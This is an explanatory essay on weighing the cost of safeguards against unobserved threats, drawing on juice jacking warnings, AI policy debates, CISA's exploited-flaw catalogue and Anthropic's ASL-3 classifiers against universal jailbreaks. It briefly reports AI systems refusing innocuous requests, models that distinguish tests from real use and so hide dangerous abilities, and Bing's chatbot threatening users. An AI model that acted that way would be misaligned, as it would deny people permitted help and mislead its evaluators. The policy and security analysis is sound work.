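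## What does it cost to act on an unobserved threat, and what does it cost to wait?

Whether a safeguard is worth paying for depends on how often the attack happens, how much damage it would do, how much of that damage the safeguard would prevent, and what the safeguard costs. An upper bound on the attack's frequency doesn't settle the decision by itself.

### The break-even probability

On average, a safeguard is worth buying if:

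cost < probability × loss × share of the loss it prevents

Suppose a safeguard costs $2 million a year and would prevent 40 per cent of the $500 million loss from an attack. It would save $200 million if the attack happened, so it pays for itself when the yearly probability of an attack is above 2/200, or 1 per cent. The buyer only needs to know whether the probability is above that threshold. If every plausible estimate lies between 2 and 10 per cent, the safeguard is worth buying whichever estimate is right.

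The share of the loss that a safeguard prevents is easy to overestimate. *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security* (Rescorla, 2026) describes the safeguards on AI companies' own services as modestly effective and notes that sophisticated users can switch to open models. If a safeguard stops 80 per cent of the misuse of one company's model, but half of the attackers would switch to an open-weight model, it prevents 40 per cent of the loss. If three-quarters would switch, it prevents only 20 per cent, and the break-even probability doubles to 2 per cent.

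For this reason, Rescorla recommends focusing on the downstream effects of misuse. Calling her grandson works against every kind of impostor, so the probability that matters to the grandmother is that of a call from any impostor, whether or not the voice is cloned.

### Uncertain probabilities and irreversible harm

A buyer can still use the rule when analysts disagree about the probability. Suppose one analyst puts it at 0.2 per cent and another at 3 per cent, and the buyer finds them equally convincing. The average is 1.6 per cent, so the safeguard is worth buying even though the first analyst thinks it is a waste of money.

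| Yearly probability | Average loss prevented | Gain or loss after paying $2 million |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | $0.4 million | −$1.6 million |
| 1% | $2 million | 0 |
| 1.6% | $3.2 million | +$1.2 million |
| 3% | $6 million | +$4 million |

The calculation needs an average of this kind, because a buyer who used the upper bound from a run of cases without AI would pay for too many safeguards.

We can also use the table to calculate how much it is worth paying to find out which estimate is right. If the lower one is, a study that showed this would save the buyer $1.6 million a year. There is a 50 per cent chance of that, so the study is worth up to $0.8 million for each year its answer stays useful. Delaying the safeguard for a year to wait for the study would cost $1.2 million on average, so the buyer does better to pay for both now and cancel the safeguard if the study shows that it isn't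 needed.

That works only if the buyer can cancel. Suppose the alternative is a $20 million system that lasts ten years, so the yearly cost is the same. If the probability turns out to be 0.1 per cent, a buyer who cancels the yearly contract after one year has lost $1.8 million, while one who built the system will lose $18 million over the decade. A buyer therefore needs less evidence to justify a measure that can be undone than a permanent one with the same yearly cost.

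The case for acting early is stronger when the harm would be irreversible. People can learn from a recoverable loss and protect themselves against the next one, but a company bankrupted by its first attack can't. A company facing that risk may sensibly pay more for protection than the average loss it prevents, just as homeowners pay more for fire insurance than they get back on average. Some decisions about AI are also irreversible. A company can restore access to a user it wrongly blocked, but it can't recall a model once thousands of people have downloaded its weights.

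The rule gives much less guidance when the possible loss is enormous. For a $1 trillion loss, the $2 million safeguard would pay for itself at a yearly probability of one in 200,000. No evidence discussed so far could distinguish that probability from one in 20 million, and the same calculation would justify hundreds of other safeguards against imagined catastrophes. To choose among safeguards for threats like these, people need a reason that doesn't depend on the size of the imagined loss, such as the result of a test of what a model can do.

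### Juice jacking

Official warnings about public phone chargers show what can happen when governments act on a demonstration of an attack. In "juice jacking", someone tampers with a charging port to steal data from phones or infect them. The example doesn't involve AI, but the warnings are old enough to check against what happened afterward.

In 2011, researchers from Aries Security built a charging kiosk at the DEF CON hacker conference to show visitors that many phones would share data with any computer they were plugged into. Phone makers then changed their software so that a phone asks its owner before transferring data, according to KrebsOnSecurity (2023), the security news site that coined the term "juice jacking." AARP's *The FBI Is Warning About 'Juice Jacking.' Are Public Charging Stations Safe?* describes further demonstrations against iPhones in 2013 and some Samsung phones in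 2016.

On 6 April 2023 the FBI's Denver office tweeted that "bad actors have figured out ways to use public USB ports" to infect devices. Most readers would think criminals were already doing it. The US Federal Communications Commission issued a similar warning five days later. Snopes (2023), a fact-checking site, found that neither agency had given any figures.

The FBI told CBS News that no specific incident had prompted its tweet. According to KrebsOnSecurity, the FBI also said the tweet stemmed from the FCC's warning, while the FCC said it was keeping a 2019 advisory up to date and had seen no rise in complaints. Neither agency had a case, even though the two warnings looked like independent confirmation.

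*Why You Should Think Twice Before Charging Your Phone at Airport Kiosks* (NTD, 2025) quotes the FCC as saying it "is not aware of any confirmed instances". Brian Markus, one of the researchers behind the 2011 kiosk, told KrebsOnSecurity that he didn't know of any public account of one either.

The lack of reports is fairly good evidence that the attack is rare. A single theft would probably go undetected, because a victim would seldom connect stolen data with a charger used a week earlier. But rigged kiosks sit in public places, and if a campaign were large enough to threaten ordinary travellers, somebody would probably have found one.

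The threat could still change. Markus thought the risk might have grown since 2011 because the equipment had become small and cheap. *ChoiceJacking* (Draschbacher, Maar and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated a new family of attacks that got past the phones' permission prompts. All but one of the affected manufacturers acknowledged the problem and were working on fixes. The new techniques made the attack feasible again on phones without the fixes, but the paper did not show that any criminal had used it.

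The decision rule's result depends on the precaution. AARP puts the price of a USB data blocker, an adapter that lets power through but not data, at about $7. If an attack would cost its victim $1,000 and the blocker always works, it pays for itself only if the owner's chance of encountering a rigged charger is above 0.7 per cent. A chance that high seems unlikely for an attack with no confirmed cases. Carrying a charger one already owns costs almost nothing, so a much smaller risk would justify it.

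### What early warnings and safeguards cost

Even free advice takes up attention. Moren (2023) quotes the technology journalist Dan Goodin, who complains that the charger warnings "divert attention away from bigger security threats", such as weak passwords and missing updates, and may lead people to give up on security altogether. AARP contrasts juice jacking with card skimming, in which thieves attach hidden readers to cash machines and petrol pumps. The FBI estimates that skimming costs more than $1 billion a year.

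Many security professionals share Goodin's view. According to CyberScoop, more than 80 of them, including a former head of CISA, signed an open letter asking for an end to outdated advice, such as never charging a device from a public USB port, and for more attention to password managers, software updates and multi-factor authentication. The campaign's newsletter, Hacklore, later noted a report in *The Times* that the FCC had taken down its page on juice jacking. But the US Transportation Security Administration had repeated the warning as recently as March 2025, according to Communications of the ACM's *Juice Jacking*. Public fatigue is a reasonable concern, but nobody in this dispute has measured how many people stopped listening to security advice because of such warnings.

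The evidence that exaggerated threats draw security money away from common attacks is also indirect. Verizon found that most of the flaws CISA lists as under attack are not fully repaired. A security team with such a backlog has no spare hours, so time spent on an attack nobody has seen is taken from fixing flaws that criminals are using. Work on a new threat can still be justified, but a manager should ask which known repair it will delay.

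Acting on an unobserved threat can also burden honest users. AI systems sometimes refuse innocuous requests, and Rescorla observes that this gives users a reason to try again. A student who rewords a question until the model answers behaves much like someone looking for a jailbreak, which may make real attackers harder to identify.

Warnings about fakes can also lead people to reject what is real, and politicians can use the same doubt to disown authentic recordings. Bhatti and colleagues found that listeners often mistake human voices for AI, so a grandmother who has heard many warnings about clones might well hang up on a grandson who has really crashed his car. Advice to "listen for signs of AI" makes this problem worse, but advice to call back on a known number avoids it because she doesn't have to judge the voice.

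### What waiting costs

Laws can take years to take effect. The European Parliament passed the EU's AI Act in March 2024, but its main requirements for high-risk systems will not apply until December 2027 at the earliest. Canada introduced an AI bill in 2022 that never became law. If the yearly probability in the invented case is 3 per cent, each year of delay costs $4 million on average, after subtracting the price of the safeguard. A government that starts drafting only after the first proven attack adds the years of lawmaking to the years it has already lost. But slow lawmaking is also a reason for care, because a bad rule that took four years to introduce may take as long to remove.

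Harm can also begin long before anyone proves it. *A Decade of Healthcare Cyber Threats* (Rahi, Siddika and colleagues, 2026) cites a CISA advisory about Volt Typhoon, a group of state-sponsored hackers who kept undetected access to critical infrastructure for more than five years. An operator who waited for evidence of an intrusion before acting would have done so while the hackers already had access.

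*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) gives the example of the space shuttle *Challenger*, which had launched successfully nine times before it broke apart in 1986. Those successes contributed to engineers' neglect of safety warnings, but they were weak evidence of safety, because nine successes alone can't rule out a failure rate as high as 28 per cent per launch.

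While defenders wait for proof that criminals are using a method, some of those criminals may gain months of practice. In November 2026, for example, Google found an automated system that turned security updates into working attacks. The system was already complete when defenders learned of it.

Early warnings can also produce the evidence people are waiting for. Casper and colleagues quote historians of science on the ozone hole and global warming. Scientists predicted the damage before anyone had detected it, and the predictions led people to look for it.

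These historical cases don't show how often early warnings turn out to be right. People remember *Challenger*, tobacco and the ozone layer because the warnings were correct, while critics of exaggerated warnings choose cases like juice jacking. A fair comparison would start with a list of warnings that someone drew up before knowing which were right.

### How much evidence should a law need?

Bengio and colleagues use the term "evidence dilemma" to describe the drawbacks of both acting early and waiting, but they don't choose between the two or recommend a particular policy in their report. They give one reason to doubt that waiting will make the choice easier. AI models have become more likely to distinguish a test from real use, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed before release.

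Supporters of evidence-based policy worry that governments will commit to rules against harms that may never appear. Casper and colleagues quote several of them. When California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed the AI safety bill SB 1047, he said the state's approach had to rest on "empirical evidence and science". The investor Martin Casado argued that governments should depart from existing rules only once they understand AI's marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds to that of existing computer systems. Casado's condition is close to asking for evidence of uplift.

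Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor raise a deeper objection, arguing that it isn't meaningful to estimate the probability of the risk from artificial general intelligence because there are no past data to calibrate the estimate against. The same objection applies to any unprecedented kind of misuse, and if it is right, nobody can supply the probability that the decision rule needs. Working out the break-even probability partly answers the objection, since people who can't agree on a number may still agree that it is above 1 per cent, but this doesn't help when the break-even point is one in 200,000.

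Bommasani, Arora and colleagues (2025) give the fullest statement of this position in *Advancing Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*, a *Science* paper whose 20 authors include Narayanan. They want policy to draw on evidence and to help produce more of it. Nobody has settled which standard of evidence suits AI, and they point out that standards differ between fields. Health officials usually expect trials or observational data, while economic officials also accept theoretical forecasts.

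They do not recommend sitting still. They want governments to:

- encourage companies to test models before release, with outside help;
- require large AI companies to tell the public more about their safety practices;
- monitor harm after release;
- protect independent researchers from being sued or banned for testing models in good faith;
- strengthen defences outside AI, for instance by working with vendors of the biological materials that a weapon-maker would need.

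The last of these resembles Rescorla's advice. It is the easiest to justify before anyone has seen an attack because it also reduces risks unrelated to AI.

Casper and colleagues published their criticism five months earlier, so they were answering a 2024 article by many of the same people. That article argued that risks should meet a high standard of evidence before governments adopt "highly committal" policies. Casper and colleagues agree that evidence is indispensable, but argue that setting the standard too high makes evidence harder to get. AI companies hold much of the information and disclose it selectively. For example, Microsoft never published a report on what had gone wrong after its Bing chatbot threatened some users in 2023. Researchers also study what is easy to measure, so a government that relies on existing evidence will neglect harms that are hard to study.

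They also accuse industries of using calls for evidence to delay regulation, and quote S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco, who came to regard the demand for scientific proof as "a formula for inaction and delay". They add that five of the 2024 article's 17 authors had ties to AI businesses that it did not disclose. Those ties are a good reason to check the argument, but they don't refute it. The *Science* paper itself acknowledges that tobacco and fossil fuel companies exploited uncertainty.

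Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with AI, from process regulation, which governs how they do it, for example by requiring them to register a model, document its risks or report incidents. In food law, a ban on an ingredient is substantive, and a requirement to print nutrition facts is process. Casper and colleagues accept that weak evidence can be a legitimate reason to postpone a substantive rule, but they argue that it is a reason to adopt process rules, because those rules are meant to produce the missing information.

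They list 15 such measures. In February 2025, they judged that the EU had fully adopted nine, while the United States and Britain had adopted one each. California and New York have since passed laws that require leading developers to report certain incidents.

Casper and colleagues argue persuasively for process rules, but their comparison is too simple. They call some extra paperwork "practically negligible" next to the long list of risks that AI poses to society, but they don't measure the paperwork. A registration rule also wouldn't prevent all of those harms, so the paperwork should be weighed against the harms the rule would prevent, plus the value of the better decisions it would lead to.

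By mid-2025 the two groups agreed on much, including outside testing, disclosure, incident reporting and protection for researchers. They still differed on what to do when nobody knows how much risk AI adds. Bommasani and colleagues make this added, or marginal, risk central to deciding whether and how to intervene. Casper and colleagues reply that any forecast of it will be partly speculative. They also defend, at least for process requirements, rules that apply once a model's training passes a certain cost or amount of computing power. Bommasani and colleagues warn against relying on such thresholds alone.

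Later work considers who should supply and judge the evidence. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) proposes a role for one of the largest AI research conferences. The conference's independence would be open to question, because Casper and colleagues found that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta were all among its 20 largest sources of papers in 2023. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026) examines the evidence that members of the public and organisations cite when they comment on proposed American AI policy. It distinguishes "issue advocates", whose evidence narrows the options towards a policy they favour, from "honest brokers", whose evidence widens them. A high standard of evidence may favour whoever can afford to supply the most, so regulators need to know whether their evidence comes from issue advocates or honest brokers.

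### Software flaws: known, exploited and widespread

Software security has a working method for handling more possible attacks than anyone can prevent. Public catalogues list known flaws, each with an identifier called a CVE. CISA keeps a much shorter list, the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue, of flaws that attackers have used. It began in November 2021 with 311 entries and had 1,484 by December 2025, according to UZCERT's *CISA KEV Catalog Expands*. It had 1,814 in early December 2026, according to 0dayNews' *CISA KEV Remediation Deadlines*.

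Attackers are known to have exploited only a small share of known software flaws. Resilient Cyber's *Vulnerability Exploitation in the Wild* puts the share at 5 to 6 per cent, though this estimate is older and may no longer hold. At that rate, a team that repaired 100 flaws at random would fix only about five or six that attackers are known to have used. In the sample studied in *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025), 13 of 600 flaws from Microsoft's monthly updates, or about 2 per cent, were in CISA's catalogue of exploited flaws.

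Few exploited flaws are common targets. Cyentia's *A Visual Exploration of Exploitation in the Wild* reports that half of them never turn up in more than 0.02 per cent of organisations, and that fewer than 5 per cent affect more than one organisation in ten. A known flaw may therefore not be exploited, and exploitation of a flaw may not be widespread. Likewise, a voice-clone scam may be possible but unobserved, or observed but uncommon.

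US federal civilian agencies must fix each flaw in the catalogue by a set date. *Security Check-in Quick Hits* (Trent, 2026) describes four flaws that CISA added on 20 November 2026 with a deadline three days later. Three scored 9.8 out of 10 for severity, but the fourth scored 6.5, so an agency that fixed flaws in order of severity might have left it for months. In September, CISA announced that it would end its weekly bulletin of new flaws. *CISA Retires Weekly Vulnerability Bulletin in Risk-Based Pivot* (Kovacs, 2026) connects this with a new directive for agencies to set priorities by real-world risk.

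The catalogue covers only past attacks, so many defenders combine it with a forecast. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) publishes a daily probability that attackers will exploit a given flaw within the next 30 days, as *Ties at the Top* (2026) explains. Defenders can use this as the probability in the decision rule, a figure that hardly any other field covered here has. They can repair a flaw with a high score before anyone has reported an attack, and leave a low-scoring one until the next routine update.

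The combination misses a good deal:

- CISA's list is incomplete. *GitHub Engagement Signals for CVE Prioritization* (2026) compared a version with 1,513 entries with a list from the security company VulnCheck, which had 4,599.
- Listing comes late. According to Aviatrix's *Anatomy of the KEV Catalog*, the median time from a flaw's disclosure to its listing has been between 15 and 44 days since 2023, and attacks often begin before the listing.
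- Forecasts give little warning of many attacks. *Conflicting Scores* found that fewer than 20 per cent of the flaws in the catalogue had ever had an EPSS score above 0.5 before CISA listed them, and 22.4 per cent had no earlier score at all.

An accurate forecast can still give low scores to flaws that are later exploited. If 1,000 flaws each have a 2 per cent chance of exploitation, we would expect attackers to exploit about 20 of them, and all 20 will have had low scores. The missing scores are a more serious weakness than the low ones, because they leave defenders with no forecast to act on.

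A lack of records can also mislead defenders about whole stages of an attack. Rahi and colleagues found few records of how attackers prepare to break into hospitals' systems, because preparation leaves few traces. They advise hospitals to treat that gap as a limit of the data and to keep monitoring for early signs. They also note that the threat models for AI systems in hospitals come mainly from laboratory demonstrations, so defenders can't yet use a list of exploited flaws to decide which of those attacks to address first.

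This method would be difficult to copy for scams or biological weapons. It depends on a shared list of specific flaws, and a scam that uses a cloned voice doesn't exploit a flaw of that kind. It also needs a steady supply of real attacks to train a forecaster on.

### Anthropic's biological safeguards

For biological misuse, a test of a model's capabilities can substitute for a record of attacks. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards, which were stronger than those on any of its earlier models. Anthropic said in *Activating ASL3 Protections* that it had not yet established whether the model needed them.

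Anthropic's policy set a capability threshold, which a model reached if it could significantly help people with a basic scientific education to obtain, produce or deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The policy required stronger protection if a model reached the threshold, and also if the company had not yet determined that the model was far enough below it, so the company could not wait for proof before adding protection.

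The previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, had been far enough below the threshold for Anthropic to rule out the need for the safeguards. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reports that Opus 4 did clearly better on some of the relevant tests, and that some outside testers found it qualitatively different from any model they had tried. Anthropic could no longer rule out the need for the safeguards, and determining whether a model needed them was taking longer as models approached the threshold. It had also decided in advance to apply them early, so that it would be ready before they became necessary and could start finding and fixing their faults.

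The first safeguard was a set of classifiers, separate AI models that checked what users typed and what Claude wrote, and blocked a narrow range of material, at first only about biological weapons. They mainly targeted universal jailbreaks, which can reliably get a model to answer a long series of dangerous questions. The second was a set of more than 100 security controls that protected the model's weights from theft, including limits on how fast data could leave the company's systems. Theft would be irreversible, because a thief could run the model without any classifiers.

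Anthropic called false positives "inevitable" but expected them to affect only a narrow range of traffic. It said the classifiers also needed a moderate amount of extra computing power. It offered exemptions to vetted organisations it already had a relationship with. A large laboratory could get one more easily than a student or an independent scientist, so the remaining false positives were probably a bigger problem for people without an institution behind them.

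Even a very accurate classifier would block mostly honest users, because dangerous requests are rare. Suppose 100 of 10 million conversations come from people trying to make a weapon. A classifier that catches 90 of them and wrongly blocks one honest conversation in 1,000 would also stop about 10,000 honest ones, or about 111 for each dangerous one it caught. The classifier may still be worth using if a refusal delays a biologist by ten minutes and a weapon could kill thousands, but not if the weapon-makers would simply move to another model.

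Critics doubted Anthropic's commitment to the safeguards. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum from the day of the release, accused the company of retreating from its earlier promises and noted that such policies were voluntary. Anthropic set the threshold, ran most of the tests and interpreted the results, while also wanting to sell the model. Bommasani and colleagues cite media reports that pressure to release models quickly may be reducing the quality of companies' tests, which would make precautions that depend on those tests less reliable.

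Later events give some support to acting early. Several other companies took similar precautions in 2025. By September 2026, when Anthropic's concern had extended from novices to sophisticated users, it had more than a year's experience running the classifiers. But this doesn't show that Opus 4 needed them, and the trial of novices with mid-2025 models was too small to settle whether it did.

In Anthropic's five biological cases, the safeguards blocked some of the work and let much of it through. Nobody has observed a novice carry out a biological attack with AI help, but that doesn't show whether the safeguards stopped one or no novice tried.

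Anthropic reserved the right to remove the safeguards if further tests showed that a model didn't need them, which limited the harm of adding them unnecessarily. If a company published how many legitimate requests its classifiers blocked and set a date for deciding whether to keep the classifiers, outsiders could check that a temporary precaution had not become permanent by default.
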